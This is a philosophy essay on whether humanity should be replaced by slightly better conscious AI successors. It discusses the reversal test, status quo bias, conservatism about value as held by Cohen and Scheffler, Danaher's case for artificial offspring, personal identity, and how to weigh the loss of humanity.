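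The double test separates two meanings of "status quo", the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. These usually coincide, but when the poison disappears, people can preserve the level only by intervening. Few want to do so, which suggests that people never had a good reason to think 100 was the best level.

### Would we want slightly worse successors?

Neither paper on the reversal test deals with AI successors, but we can apply the test to the button. People who refuse to replace humanity with slightly better beings would also refuse to replace it with slightly worse ones, so they seem to claim that the quality of human life is at exactly the right level.

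But value conservatives make no such claim. They would be glad if human lives went somewhat better, as long as people remained recognisably human, and they would object to successors whose lives were exactly as good as ours. They object to the end of humanity, which replacement by either better or worse beings would bring about, rather than to a change in the quality of life. Similarly, a widower who refuses to swap his late wife's piano for a better or worse one doesn't think that its tone is ideal.

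A successionist could apply the test to a more suitable quantity, such as how readily people let existing things go. A conservative who thinks it would be bad to lose languages, crafts and institutions faster than we do now would have to say whether it would be good to lose them more slowly. Many conservatives would say yes, and so pass the test. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about Sandel, who seems to think that parents already have too much control over their children's traits. The test would be a bigger problem for someone who thought that we now abandon old things at exactly the right rate.

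The reversal test is also less decisive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote, because it is less surprising for the best point to lie somewhere in a wide range than in a narrow one. The successors' lives would be only slightly better than ours, but replacing a species is about as large a change as people could make. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, also argues that Bostrom and Ord overestimate how often the test is useful and overlook a way for defenders of the status quo to answer it.

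### If AIs already held our place

To apply the double reversal test, suppose a virus makes everybody infertile, and the last humans create conscious AIs so that someone will be left to appreciate the Earth. The AIs' lives go somewhat better than human lives did. Centuries later, the AIs discover a cure for the virus and a store of frozen human embryos. They could bring humanity back, but only by making no more AIs and gradually dying out themselves. If we think they shouldn't do this, a successionist will say that we have accepted a world of AIs in place of humans, and that we should accept it without the virus too.

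This is less damaging than the story about the poison. Raising average intelligence from 100 to 110 destroys nothing that anyone cherishes, whereas replacing humans with AIs, or AIs with humans, ends a civilisation. Cohen's rule gives a reason not to end either one. So a conservative can consistently say that people should not press the button and that the AIs should leave the embryos in the freezer, though anyone who loves humanity will find the second answer hard to accept.

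Some people would give the opposite answer and want humans back. Their view may be wrong for other reasons, but it isn't status quo bias. Nebel suggests that we have good evidence of the bias when someone would drop a preference on learning that the state they prefer isn't the current one. These people would keep theirs, because they would prefer humans whichever species was in charge. Scheffler's account explains their answer better than Cohen's does, just as it better explains why some fellows want the old All Souls back.

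### Cohen's reply and why Nebel rejects it

Cohen knew about the reversal test and thought it didn't apply to conservatism. Bostrom and Ord discuss only whether the consequences of a change would be good overall, and leave open whether some acts are wrong for other reasons. Cohen objects to happily exchanging the statues because of how a person who does so treats the first statue, not because of the consequences.

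Nebel replies that a principle about how to act can still affect which outcomes are better. Suppose two strangers are drowning, and you can save them only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who will then drown. Taking it would be better if only the number of deaths mattered. But you would be killing your mother, and Nebel finds it plausible that the world in which you refuse is better overall, partly because you act rightly in it. Similarly, if we have reason to preserve the statue, a world in which we preserve it is better in one respect. Cohen's principle would then affect the value of outcomes, so the test could apply to it.

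A strict follower of Cohen could deny that acting rightly makes the world better. This would not help much, because Nebel restates the test to cover preferences of any kind, and Cohen certainly preferred that All Souls survive. Nebel therefore still suspects that conservatism reflects status quo bias, but denies that this makes it irrational.

To pass the reversal test, someone who prefers the present state has to give a reason for preferring it. A large rise or fall in human intelligence might destroy valuable existing ways of life. If existing valuable things give us reasons to preserve them, as conservatism holds, we have some reason to oppose both changes. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh that reason. The button is a clearer case, because replacing humanity means losing it, whereas people can become more intelligent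 without losing most of what they value.

This defence covers only some of the preferences that psychologists have studied. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter one that people had preferred in blind tastings, and customers were so annoyed that the company brought the old one back. Nebel doubts that conservatism justifies their annoyance, because the original drink isn't valuable for its own sake, though some people might regard it as part of their culture. The principle gives even less support to the students who kept their imaginary municipal bonds.

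Nebel also considers people who think all our reasons depend on what we want. They often call status quo bias irrational but have trouble explaining why. Learning more facts doesn't always remove the bias, since the students who kept their bonds knew as much about the alternatives as the others did. Requiring us to ignore what currently exists when we form our preferences would assume that existence doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute. These people also can't dismiss the bias simply because "now" depends on when somebody is choosing, since "me" depends on who is choosing and it is rational to care about what happens to me.

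### Preferences that change with what exists

Conservatism leads to preferences that reverse depending on what already exists. Suppose a town has room for either a bandstand or a fountain, and each would be worth 100. If one is already there, its existence adds 10 to the town's reasons for keeping it, so the town should prefer whichever it has.

| What the town has now | Case for the bandstand | Case for the fountain | The town prefers |
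| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandstand | 110 | 100 | Bandstand |
| Fountain | 100 | 110 | Fountain |

Economists call such preferences reference-dependent, because they depend on people's starting point. The town prefers the bandstand when it has the bandstand, and the fountain when it has the fountain. It never prefers each to the other at the same time, which would be incoherent. A dishonest contractor also couldn't keep charging the town to swap one for the other and back, because it would turn down the first swap.

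These preferences are still somewhat odd, because the townspeople know that if they built the fountain, they would soon have good reason to prefer it. This resembles Bader's objection that people should dread the successors beforehand but be glad of them afterwards. Nebel, however, is inclined to accept that we can reasonably be glad to have our actual partners and children, even if other people would have made our lives go better. Similarly, people can know that the successors would one day be worth keeping without having a reason to create them in our place.

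A more troubling objection is that preferences often adapt to circumstances when they shouldn't. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who live under domination may come to accept it and, in extreme cases, even prefer it. If people lived for generations under an AI that governed by its own standards, their grandchildren might prefer its rule only because they had never known anything else. The philosopher Dale Dorsey blames such cases on status quo bias. To exclude them, he proposes a rule that whether one life is better for you than another can't depend on which is more likely to happen.

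Nebel thinks this rule excludes too much. The United States may be better off keeping its customary units of measurement, but only because it already uses them and changing would be expensive. Nebel instead judges a preference by its object. Being dominated is bad because of what domination is like, so preferring it is irrational however long it has lasted. This seems right, but it requires a standard of what is good for people that doesn't depend on what they are used to. Without one, a conservative would find it hard to tell whether people living under AI rule had come to accept it or had merely given up.

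Nebel also offers a more speculative defence, based on Larry Temkin's doubts about whether we can always rank outcomes from best to worst. A very long life with two years of terrible torture seems better than an equally long life with four years of slightly milder torture, which seems better than one with eight years of torture that is milder still. If we continue, we reach a life whose only extra misery is one more mosquito bite a month, yet this seems much better than the life we started with. Temkin concludes that how good an outcome is may depend on what we compare it with. If so, we need a starting point for comparisons, and the status quo is a natural choice. Most philosophers would rather find a mistake in the torture argument than give up ranking outcomes, and Nebel claims only that the idea is worth considering.

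### Does the bias show that the principle is false?

*Against Conservatism About Value* makes the charge of bias directly. The writer finds many debunking explanations vague and implausible, but thinks this one is different because psychologists have found the tendency it requires. The conservative principle closely matches what the bias would lead us to believe, so people would probably find it attractive even if it were false. The writer concludes that the intuition is "on thin ice", then makes a separate argument about repeated replacement.

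This debunking argument is better than the story about the forager and the waterhole, which was a guess, but it gives us no evidence that the principle is false. Suppose you think Cohen's principle is as likely to be true as false, and then find that you share his reaction to the statue. If people would have that reaction 90% of the time when the principle was true and only 20% of the time when it was false, your confidence should rise from 50% to about 82%. If status quo bias would produce the reaction 80% of the time even when the principle was false, your confidence should rise only to about 53%. These invented numbers illustrate how the bias can remove nearly all the support that the reaction gave the principle, but it can't lower your confidence below the 50% you started with.

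Passing the reversal test doesn't restore that support. The conservative passes by appealing to the principle, and someone who suspects that the principle is merely the bias stated as philosophy will want a reason to believe it. Nebel acknowledges that the paper gives no new argument for conservatism and shows only what would follow if it were true. Nebel also warns that even people with a sound conservative principle may give it too much weight and use it to rationalise a dislike of change.

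Cohen's argument depends only partly on the reaction to the statue. He also claims that nobody can cherish a thing while being indifferent to its destruction. That claim is based on what cherishing is, and no experiment with bonds or mugs casts doubt on it. His claim that every existing thing of value deserves to be cherished is more open to the charge of status quo bias, because people are likely to accept it only if they already feel that such things should be kept.

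The preference for the status quo that the experiments show also doesn't explain why we mourn only some of the things we are reluctant to give up. The students in the office question wanted a large discount to leave their building, but we wouldn't expect them to mourn it as people mourn cathedrals and colleges. Conservatives can say that cathedrals and colleges are worth cherishing and most offices aren't. A debunker might answer that we are just more attached to cathedrals. That would explain the grief without Cohen's principle, but it wouldn't count against Scheffler's account.

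A fair test of Cohen's principle needs a case in which neither option is the status quo. O'Brien's Mirrored Histories comes close, and it leaves only a weak preference for the history without the destruction. Even that preference might come from loss aversion, our tendency to mind a loss more than we welcome an equal gain. If people are much more reluctant to give up existing things in ordinary cases than in this one, then much of their reluctance probably comes from status quo bias or from attachment. In that case, someone with no attachment to humanity should be wary of relying on that reluctance when deciding about the button.

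## Whether AI successors could carry on what we value

Scheffler gives people a reason to want others to come after them, but those others may not have to be human. A novelist who hopes for future readers, for example, may not mind whether they are humans or AIs. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher uses Scheffler's account of the collective afterlife to argue for building human-like AIs. If the argument works, good successors could give the last humans much of what Scheffler thinks they would otherwise lose.

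### Artificial offspring as a collective afterlife

By "artificial offspring" Danaher means beings that people construct, and that think and value much as we do but are sturdier. The model is Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Such beings would not need parents or a childhood. Nor should they be far more intelligent than we are, because they might then stop caring about our projects. The argument has five steps:

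1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to secure what gives our lives meaning.
3. We therefore have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to secure a collective afterlife of the right kind than having biological children is.
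5. We therefore have reason to create artificial offspring.

Scheffler's collective afterlife is the life of humanity. Danaher widens it to include any human-like beings, and defends the change by returning to the infertility scenario, where people despair over the absence of strangers who would never have been their own descendants. Danaher concludes that genetic ties can't be what matters, and thinks we want somebody to live roughly as we do, with similar values and aspirations, and to build on our knowledge and art. The scenario does suggest that we care about more than our own family lines. But the missing strangers would have been human as well as human-like, so we can't tell from the despair whether we would miss humans in particular or human-like beings in general.

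Danaher supports the fourth step by arguing that AIs would be better heirs than our children. They could work tirelessly at science and be less prone to distraction and weakness of will. They would need no oxygen or water and could live long enough to travel between stars, so they could continue our projects after the Sun had destroyed the Earth. Creating them would also avoid some of the harms of reproduction, such as the unequal burden on women and the risk that a child will inherit a painful disease. Danaher isn't certain that a longer future makes present lives more meaningful, but thinks we should prepare in case it does.

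Danaher argues that we have reason to create AI successors because doing so would make our lives more meaningful now, whereas Shiller argues from the successors' own well-being. Other considerations can outweigh Danaher's reason. Danaher also doesn't ask anyone to stop having children, and suggests that children and AI successors could both provide a collective afterlife. Having both kinds of heir makes it more likely that somebody will carry on our projects, and pressing the button gets rid of one of them. So Danaher's argument supports making AIs but, taken by itself, counts against replacing ourselves with them. It also helps the successionist, because if it is right, the last humans would be less likely to lose heart.

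Some people doubt that artificial offspring would feel anything. Danaher replies that we can only infer that other humans are conscious, from their behaviour and likeness to us, and that we should judge AIs the same way. But other humans also have brains like ours, and designers could build an AI to imitate conscious behaviour. Other people suspect that our values depend on having bodies like ours. Danaher thinks AIs could have bodies that deal with the world in similar ways, and that pursuing knowledge and art and relieving suffering don't depend much on biology anyway.

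Another objection is that we could make our biological children sturdier instead. Danaher answers that children without our frailties would need so much redesign that they would count as artificial too, and that altering a human body is riskier than building a new being from scratch. Danaher accepts that the project could waste resources or produce dangerous machines, and recommends proceeding slowly and carefully. Some worry that superior AIs would look down on us, but Danaher takes hope from the growing respect for disabled people. This is weak evidence of how AIs would treat humans, because it concerns only how humans treat one another.

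A deeper problem is Scheffler's claim that many of our values depend on human vulnerability. For example, beings who never fell ill would have little use for the patience of a good nurse. Danaher replies that AIs could still suffer accidents, attacks and power failures. He also proposes a test in which the whole next generation consists of AIs like Data, and a disaster will destroy them thirty days after your death. He expects this to dismay us about as much as Scheffler's original doomsday scenario, and concludes that we can care as much about an artificial future as about a human one.

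The test doesn't quite show this. Someone whose house has burned down may be desperate to save the garden shed without thinking the shed is as good as the house. A fairer test is how we would feel on first learning that everyone in the next generation would be an AI. Most people would probably be much less distressed than if they learned there would be no next generation, but they would still be sorry.

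### Does the chain of generations have to be human?

Scheffler is less hopeful about robots. As Blumenthal-Barby notes in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, he imagines caregiver robots and doesn't think they would be enough. But a caregiver robot can make an old man's last years safer without carrying on anything he cared about, so we can conclude little from this example about artificial offspring who would read his books and finish his research.

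Scheffler's later description of future generations is a more serious obstacle for Danaher. He pictures a chain in which every generation brings the next into being in the familiar way, and AIs would not come about like that. Yet Scheffler also calls it reductionist to see our successors only as biological descendants, and attaches no importance to any particular family line. In *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, Crocker (2021) imagines cases without the familiar link between generations to find out what it adds.

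Suppose scientists clone a human being from an Egyptian mummy. The clone joins the chain of human births in a very unfamiliar way, but Crocker sees no reason why our love for our species should not extend to the clone. Now suppose aliens kidnap everyone in Calgary and raise their descendants to know nothing about life on Earth. The familiar chain of births continues, but the descendants share none of our projects or traditions. We might still love them, and even send them parcels, but Crocker thinks we would no longer have reasons of interest, valuation or reciprocity to care how they fared.

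In another case, aliens crash-land in P. D. James's infertile world when the youngest humans are in their seventies. Expecting never to see their own kind again, the aliens eagerly take up human culture. They soon debate whether Hamlet was really mad, and one of them helps a man add to his collection of beer-bottle caps. Crocker thinks the last humans might still regret the end of their species, but less than if their whole culture were ending too.

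Among the Calgarians, humans are still born but human culture is lost, while the aliens carry on human culture though no more humans are born. If we react to these cases as Crocker expects, three of Scheffler's four reasons depend on culture and only love depends on the species. Crocker thinks AIs could also carry on human culture, and that our view of them would depend almost entirely on whether we thought they could be conscious. The successors in the button case are conscious, so the three reasons that depend on culture would count against pressing the button only if the successors ignored human culture.

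Love is harder to transfer. Scheffler approvingly quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who had a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" for human life to continue. Bennett wanted there to be descendants of the people alive today, not merely animals that fitted some general description. AIs could not satisfy this wish by resembling us, any more than a very similar child could satisfy parents who wanted their own child back. The kind of love Wallace describes is easier to satisfy, because it responds to the meanings that humanity has sustained, and Crocker's aliens would sustain many of them.

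Scheffler also mentions a wish that good successors might fulfil. People want what he calls a personalised relation to the future. They like to think that if they could return after their deaths, they would still be socially at home. The future then seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. By this standard, a Canadian today might feel more at home among Crocker's aliens than among the great-grandchildren of the kidnapped Calgarians. Since the AIs would arrive while people were still alive, the last humans could also befriend some of their successors and expect these friends to remember them.

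### Preserving what we value or preserving valuing

Crocker's aliens keep *Hamlet* in circulation, and they also care about it. Seana Shiffrin, commenting on Scheffler's lectures, asked whether we want to preserve the things we value or valuing itself. Human history suggests that valuing matters more than the particular things we value. Our great-grandparents loved songs, saints and sports that hardly anyone now remembers. They might be sad to learn this, but most would surely prefer it to a world in which machines played their songs with no one listening.

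If so, AIs could carry on something important even if they lost interest in most of what humans had made. But it is not enough that they value something. A civilisation of AIs might devote itself to counting blades of grass, thrilled by each new total and grieving when somebody lost count. These AIs would value something and feel real joy and sorrow, but few of us would think they were continuing what we had begun.

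People probably want something between the two. Grandchildren who give up their grandparents' religion after years of argument may still have inherited the habit of arguing about how to live and many of the concerns that led them to change their minds. The grandparents may be disappointed, but they could have followed the reasoning. AIs that started from human values and revised them in this way would be heirs in a fuller sense than AIs that arrived at excellent values independently, because we would have passed something on to them.

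### Successors who feel nothing

People might also one day want successors because they could no longer save themselves. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, think we should try to preserve humanity, but they propose creating robot successors if a changing climate or an incurable virus brings us to the brink of extinction. They borrow Kahane's idea that if nothing outside the Earth has value, the end of life here might end all value in the universe. Saving even part of that value would then be very important.

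Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a seriously ill girl plans for a robot, Klara, to take her daughter's place if she dies. Klara must learn the girl's behaviour and attitudes well enough to impersonate her. Other robots could similarly learn the voices, tastes, memories and affections of particular people. Since nobody could build billions of them, people would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça would have a machine-learning system make these choices, because they doubt that the world's cultures and religions could agree. But somebody would have to tell the system what to look for in a good successor, and people would disagree about that.

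Lavazza and Vilaça think these robots would probably not be conscious as we are, but would still preserve part of the value of human life. The robots could treat one another well and continue acquiring knowledge. If all life had died out, they might also restart it from chemicals and steer its evolution towards beings like us.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Alexandre Erler replies that people might do better to spend the effort preventing extinction, including extinction caused by AI. A rogue superintelligence might also stop people from creating the robots. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of robots might be able to resist it, but Erler points out that a network that could do this could presumably save humanity too. He still thinks it sensible to have a plan in case prevention fails, and he considers how much value the robots would preserve.

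On one popular theory, a chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires makes you the same person over time. If an unconscious machine could have these, you might survive as one, and might even finish your projects. Erler finds this coherent but doubts that it would be worth much. Few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even to write an ambitious novel, if nobody would ever be conscious to read it. Erler also imagines a world of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each advancing science or culture further than ever before with nobody aware of it. It is hard to see much value in such a world, so our reasons for creating successors would be far stronger if they were conscious.

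This seems right, except perhaps about the possibility of restarting life. A seed vault has none of the beauty of an orchard, but people have good reason to build one if somebody may later plant the seeds. Unconscious robots would be worth building for the same reason if they had a real chance of bringing back conscious beings. This doesn't support pressing the button, however, because Lavazza and Vilaça are offering a kind of insurance, and having insurance against a loss is not a reason to cause it.

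### Could AIs be some of us?

If an AI could be one of us, we would not necessarily have died out in a world containing only AIs. Sauchelli argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that whether an AI could be one of us depends on what kind of thing a person is. Animalists think each of us is a human organism, so an AI without a living body could not be one of us. On the psychological view, each of us is a mind. Many people find this plausible because they expect that if a surgeon moved their brain into another body, they would go with the brain. On this view, an AI could be one of us if a computer can support a conscious mind with connected memories and plans.

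Sauchelli compares the views by imagining a damaged environment in which people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. An animalist has to call this extinction, even if the same people later return to biological bodies. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree. But the psychological view also has the odd result that, if continuous memory is essential to us, an event that wiped everyone's memory would threaten our existence even if it left every body unharmed.

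Sauchelli doesn't choose between these theories, but doubts that an AI system, at least of the current kind, can be one of us, because non-biological systems may be unable to have our kind of consciousness. Sauchelli adds that AIs might still deserve moral concern, as some animals do. In the button case the successors are conscious, so the doubt about consciousness doesn't apply to them, and people who accept the psychological view might conclude that pressing the button would not end humanity.

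That conclusion would be too quick. A theory of what each of us is explains what it takes for you or me to go on existing, but it doesn't show that every being of the same kind belongs to the group we love. Martians might have minds just like ours, but if everyone on Earth died, nobody would say humanity had survived because the Martians were still alive.

Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, which would exclude both Martians and AIs. She thinks it may matter to us that those who achieve things have human bodies. Sauchelli objects that Finneron-Burns needs to explain why this bodily kinship should matter to us. Shared history is a better basis for kinship, because it can explain why we feel close to a distant descendant and not to a Martian, and it leaves open whether AIs could come to share that history.

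### Getting there by gradual steps

Suppose All Souls elects an AI to a fellowship, then another, until after a century every fellow is an AI. It is hard to say whether the college would have survived, but the case that it had would be stronger than if AIs had bought the buildings after the last human fellow died. Humanity could change in a similar way if people enhanced themselves a little in each generation, until their descendants were as different from us as the button's successors are.

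Pugh and colleagues argue that Cohen's view gives only limited grounds for opposing human enhancement. Cohen wanted a valuable thing to remain what it is, which still allows it to improve. They call a change organic if it respects a thing's existing value and does not break our sense of a shared heritage with it. The speed of a change does not settle whether it is organic. A glass tower in the middle of All Souls' main quad would harm the college even if it were built very slowly, whereas electricity could be installed in a week without harm. Human beings have already changed a good deal, with average IQ scores rising over several generations and violence declining over history, without anyone mourning the loss of human nature.

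Some enhancements help conserve what we value. Pugh and colleagues imagine Charles, whose pathological envy is ruining his marriage to Charlotte. Therapy hasn't helped, so he takes a drug that makes him less envious. Cohen thought envy might be one of the traits that together make human beings valuable, but Charles gives up some of his to keep his marriage, which he values more. Charlotte can hope the drug works without being disloyal to him, though leaving him for a less envious man would be disloyal. In general, loving someone is compatible with wanting them to improve, but not with wanting to replace them.

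This explains why someone who loves humanity could welcome a cure for ageing but refuse to press the button. However, a long series of improvements might produce beings with nothing human left in them. Cohen's man replaces his flesh with artificial parts bit by bit, and Cohen still found him ghastly. Pugh and colleagues suggest that the synthetic parts make the change inorganic, and that Cohen's view therefore gives us some reason to prefer enhancements without them. They admit that the idea of organic change needs more work. The idea will be hard to use to rule out a gradual transition to AI until someone explains why a plastic hand breaks our heritage and a mood-altering pill doesn't.

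They also notice that Cohen's bias seems, more awkwardly, to favour extending the lives of people who already exist over creating new generations. If medicine could keep everyone alive indefinitely, we might have a reason to stop having children. But if humanity is also an existing thing, as All Souls is, then new generations have a claim on us as well.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar is more worried about enhancement, because it could make us lose touch with what we now value. Ben Davies's *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* describes Agar's example, the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which alien "pod people" replace human beings. Pod people have no troublesome emotions and want above all to convert other humans. They are satisfied with their lives, and anyone who became one would be glad, but Agar thinks becoming one would still be a mistake. Similarly, people with radically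 enhanced minds might find Bach trivial and their partners dull, and we have reason to avoid this even if our enhanced selves would be content.

A defender of Cohen could use Agar's point to answer Bader's objection that people would be right to welcome the successors afterwards. If pod people's satisfaction is no reason to join them, the satisfaction of those who look back on a handover may be no reason to press the button. But the cases aren't quite alike, because by our standards the pod people have lost a great deal, whereas the successors in the button case live better than we do.

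Davies thinks Agar exaggerates some of the dangers. A music lover with an enhanced mind might tire of Bach but would probably still love music, and couples share more than intellectual interests. Davies also doubts that it matters whether the values we might lose are distinctively human. A young radical may dread turning into a ruthless capitalist like her father, even though ruthless capitalists are human too. Davies thinks it matters instead how important a value is to the person who holds it. If Davies is right, this reason against enhancement is strong for people who care deeply about their present values but weak for those who would be happy to become someone else.

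We can lose touch with a value by no longer acting on it or by no longer holding it. Davies illustrates the difference with Petra, who wants to hunt tigers. If she learns that hunting them is illegal, she may stay at home but still wish she could go, whereas if she comes to see it as cruel, she loses the wish. Agar fears that people who no longer aged would have so much to lose from an accident that they would hardly dare to go to the cinema. Davies replies that they would still love the friends they were avoiding, and would sooner or later go out to see them. Radical cognitive enhancement is more worrying because it could make someone stop caring about a friend, and they would then have no such motive to go out. The same distinction applies to people living under AI rule, who would try to recover control only as long as they still wanted it.

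Gradual change can also cause this kind of loss. Davies imagines a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years their marriage becomes an arrangement for the benefit of voters, and in the end neither of them regrets it. Yet if they had foreseen this when they were young, they would have had strong reason to resist it. Davies concludes that a series of moderate changes may be worth resisting when they add up to a radical one, even if no single step is regrettable.

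But some slow changes turn out well. People in Rome went from speaking Latin to speaking Italian without any generation abandoning its parents' language. The loss of Latin was real, but the Romans' descendants had a living language in its place, whereas the couple are left with an empty marriage. Gradual change also lets people influence where it leads, as Davies notes about partners who develop together. A slow transition to AI would therefore be better than pressing the button if people could correct its course, but it could be just as great a loss if they merely got used to each step.

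### Three possible successors

How much would survive depends on what the successors were like. We can compare three possibilities:

- A copy of human culture consists of conscious AIs that speak our languages, sing our songs and argue about *Hamlet*.
- A stranger with better values is a civilisation of conscious AIs that are kinder and fairer than we are but have no interest in anything human.
- An unconscious archivist is a system that keeps everything we have made in perfect condition and feels nothing.

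The table applies Scheffler's four reasons and Cohen's particular valuing to each of them.

| What we want to continue | Copy of human culture | Stranger with better values | Unconscious archivist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity as something we love | Partly, if we love its shared meanings; not if we love the human species | No | No |
| Our projects (interest) | Mostly, except those that need human beneficiaries | Only those the AIs happen to find useful | Records survive, but nobody benefits from the work |
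| Other things we value (valuation) | Mostly, though some depend on human bodies | Kindness and fairness, but not our songs or jokes | Objects survive, but nobody enjoys them |
| Mutual dependence (reciprocity) | Yes, once we rely on the AIs to continue our work | Hardly, since they do little for us | No, since there is nobody to owe anything to |
| Particular valuable things (Cohen) | Some traditions, if they continue unbroken; not humanity | No | Paintings and buildings, but not humanity or its living traditions |

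The stranger does worst, although it may be the best of the three by impartial standards. A utilitarian would probably prefer it and would not count its lack of interest in us as a fault. The archivist does surprisingly well on Cohen's test with objects, because it keeps the original *David* and not a replica. Whether the copy passes depends on how the AIs learn the culture. AIs that learned to sing alongside human choirs could continue a choral tradition, much as new fellows continue a college. But if they reconstructed it from recordings a thousand years after the last singer died, they would have started a new tradition that sounded like the old one.

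## How much the reasons weigh and whether they are prejudice

None of these three successors would carry on everything people care about, so a handover always loses something. We need a way to measure that loss before we can say how large an improvement would justify it, and Cohen didn't offer one.

### Fixed and proportional penalties

*Against Conservatism About Value* considers a simple measure that counts each replacement as a loss of 1,000 units of value when it happens. On this measure, if you could replace your child with another who would be happier by 1,500 units, you should do it, because you would come out 500 units ahead. The paper argues that this misses the spirit of conservatism, because conservatives would probably still refuse.

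One reader replied that the penalty could instead be a share of the value the replaced person would have generated, or a fixed sum plus a share. If your child's remaining life will contain 10,000 units of value and the penalty is 20%, replacing your child would lose 2,000 units to gain 1,500, so you should keep your child.

If the gain were a million times larger, it would matter how it arose. One new child might be happier by 1.5 billion units, or a million families might each exchange a child for a gain of 1,500 units.

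| Penalty | One child, gain of 1,500 | One child, gain of 1.5 billion | A million children, gain of 1,500 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 units per child | Replace | Replace | Replace |
| 20% of the value lost | Keep | Replace | Keep |
| Unlimited | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Only an unlimited penalty rules out the exchange when a single child would gain 1.5 billion units. Another reader thought conservatives should accept the exchange, since they are moderates who object to replacing things for marginal improvements. Most parents would never accept it, but largely because getting rid of a child wrongs the child. This objection doesn't depend on conservatism, and it doesn't apply to the button, which gets rid of nobody.

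In the earlier illustration, ten billion humans have 50 units of well-being each per century and the same number of AIs would have 51, so replacing humanity gains 10 billion units a century. If ending humanity carries a fixed penalty of 1,000 billion units, the gains offset it after a hundred centuries, and anyone who expects the AIs to last longer than that should press the button. But if the penalty is 20% of the well-being humans would have had, it is 100 billion units every century, which is more than the gain. People should then press the button only if each AI would have more than 60 units, or if there would be many more AIs, such as twenty billion with 51 units each.

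The right kind of penalty depends on whether the button destroys humanity's future as well as what exists now. Cohen's bias covers future things only if they will exist whatever we choose, and whether later generations are born depends on the button. If we therefore count only what exists today, the loss has a fixed size, and a long enough future will outweigh it. But a football club that folds also loses all the seasons it would have played. If humanity is a continuing thing like a club, the penalty should grow with the time humanity had left.

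A proportional penalty also avoids a problem about counting. Bader points out that the extra weight Cohen gives to existing things could depend on their value in several ways, and that this affects which of them we should save. Suppose we can save either a cathedral worth 100 or nine chapels worth 10 each from a flood. If every existing thing gets a bonus of 10, the cathedral counts for 110 and the chapels for 180, so we should save the chapels although they are worth less in total. If the bonus rises steeply with value, we may have to save one great building over many small ones that are worth more in total.

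If each thing got a fixed bonus, humanity would count for far more when counted as thousands of languages, religions and families than when counted as a single thing. A 20% bonus adds the same total however we divide humanity. Quigley considers this bonus, a multiplier of 1.2, moderate. We could apply it to a thing's value or, as Sass prefers, to the strength of our reason for preserving it.

### A long series of replacements

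The post makes a different objection to penalties that grow with time. Imagine a barely happy person who will live for ever. In a second world, this person dies after a hundred years and a slightly happier person takes over, who gives way to an even happier one a century later, and so on for an immense length of time. The argument is:

1. If a loss counts for as long as the lost person would have lived, each replacement makes the world worse than it would otherwise have been.
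2. If one world is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, then the first is worse than the third.
3. The world at the end of the series is therefore worse than the world with one barely happy immortal.
4. But the people at the end are so well off that their world looks like a utopia, so we should reject the view that losses count in this way.

For example, suppose the first person has 100 units of happiness per century, each replacement is 5 units happier than the last person, and each loss subtracts 10 units from the world's value in every later century. After twenty replacements, the living person has 200 units per century, but the losses also total 200, so the world's value is zero. After a thousand, the living person has 5,100 units, but the losses total 10,000, so the world's value is −4,900.

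One reader answered that we should compare whole lives, because the immortal accumulates happiness for ever and so ends up with more than anyone who lives for a century, however blissfully. But the second world still contains more happiness in total, so this answer works only if we care more about how well each life goes than about the sum. The answer also depends on the immortal dying. If we restated the argument with a series of civilisations that each fade out in comfort, nobody would lose any years of life.

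A moderate conservative has a better answer. Going straight from 100 units to 5,100 would incur only one penalty of 10, so someone who refuses each small step could accept the single large one. Similarly, a family might reasonably refuse to demolish and rebuild its house every year for a slightly better kitchen, but agree to do it once for a much better house.

The conservative can also deny that the final world is bad. In *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, Chappell wonders what Cohen would think of time travellers who changed the past so that something better existed instead. Chappell suspects that he would have no objection, unless the thing they prevented had personal value, as a child does. Cohen opposed giving up a valuable thing once we have it. If so, the bias is a reason for whoever is choosing, and depends on what exists when they choose, as reference-dependent preferences do. It doesn't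 permanently lower the value of the world, so we can't add the steps together to show that the utopia is worse than the starting point. But a conservative who says this no longer treats the bias as part of the value of outcomes.

Bader describes a series that goes wrong in the opposite direction. If existing bad things count as extra bad, a town with a smoky factory worth −10 might count it as −15 and replace it with one worth −13. The new factory would then count as −18, so the town should replace it with one worth −16. Each change looks like an improvement, but the pollution keeps getting worse. This is a good reason not to give existing bad things an extra penalty.

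### Williams and the benevolent aliens

However we measure the loss of humanity, critics can say that it seems large to us only because we are human. The philosopher Bernard Williams answered a similar charge in *The Human Prejudice*. He argued that human beings are important to us, and that we need claim no more than this when we give them special consideration. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational or self-aware they are. Williams denied that human beings are important to the universe, since it has no point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant.

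Peter Singer and others call favoring humans because they are human "speciesism", and compare it to racism and sexism. Williams replied that when racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they rarely thought it enough to mention someone's race or sex. They made claims about intelligence or moral character, which were false and helped to keep them in power. But "It's a human being" seems to be a reason that needs no further support.

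Williams admitted that this doesn't rule out prejudice, since a very deep prejudice might look the same. But critics who would rather rely on rationality or self-awareness have to explain why those matter. If they matter because we value them, then humanity matters too, because we also value it. If they matter regardless of what anybody values, the critics seem to have brought back the idea that things can be important to the universe.

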